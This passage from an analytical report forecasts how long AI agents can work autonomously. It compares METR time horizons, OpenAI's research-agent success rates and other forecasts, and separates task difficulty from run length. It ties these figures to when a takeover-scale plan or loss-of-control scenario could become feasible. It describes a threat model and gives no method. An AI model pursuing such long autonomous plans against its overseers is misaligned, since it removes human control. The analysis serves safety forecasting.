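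OpenAI's experience with real work supports a slower forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

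Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each time range puts the 50% horizon for this work at roughly 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. At that rate, OpenAI's agents would reach a working week on such tasks in mid-2028 and a working month in spring 2029. The March figure is especially uncertain because it is shorter than the shortest tasks in the data.

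Naam makes a similar case against forecasts that by 2027 agents will complete tasks that would take people years. Both sets of figures can be right if tests with clear success criteria are easier than everyday research. A takeover-scale plan would probably be more like everyday research.

Even a correct forecast of human task length would not give a date for a long run. A three-month project contains about 500 working hours, which an agent working four times as fast as a person could finish in just over five days. Agents could therefore reach the paper's mid-2028 mark without any run longer than the Fermat project. Conversely, an agent could spend a year on a task that needs only a few hours of work, if it spent most of that time waiting for replies.

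### Forecasts of run length itself

Predictions of actual run time are rare. Jellyfish forecast four-hour runs by the end of 2026, but mistakenly based this on METR's human task lengths. If the forecast referred to the longest run, it was already wrong when it appeared, because agents had worked for over 30 hours in 2025. It is more plausible as a forecast of the 99.9th percentile, which would have grown from 94 minutes at the two rates above and reached four hours between August and October 2026. Jellyfish has not published later figures that would show whether it did. The company also expects agents to be "running 24/7" in 2026–27, but does not say how long any one run would last.

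The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also confuses task difficulty with run length. It says loss-of-control scenarios would probably require AI systems to operate by themselves for extended periods, and judged in February that they could not yet do so. As evidence of rapid change, it cites a doubling every seven months in the time horizons "on which agents can autonomously operate", but those are METR's measure of how difficult a task agents can complete, not how long they run.

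Anthropic's own expectations are ambiguous in another way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the company's prediction of very powerful AI by early 2027 and quotes a description of an AI that can take on tasks lasting "hours, days, or weeks". This could be the time a person would need or the time the AI would run. In the same description, the AI works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If "weeks" refers to human time, a four-week job of 160 hours would take the AI 1.6 to 16 hours, less than many agents already run. If it refers to run time, three weeks of nonstop work at those speeds would equal 2.5 to 25 years of full-time human work.
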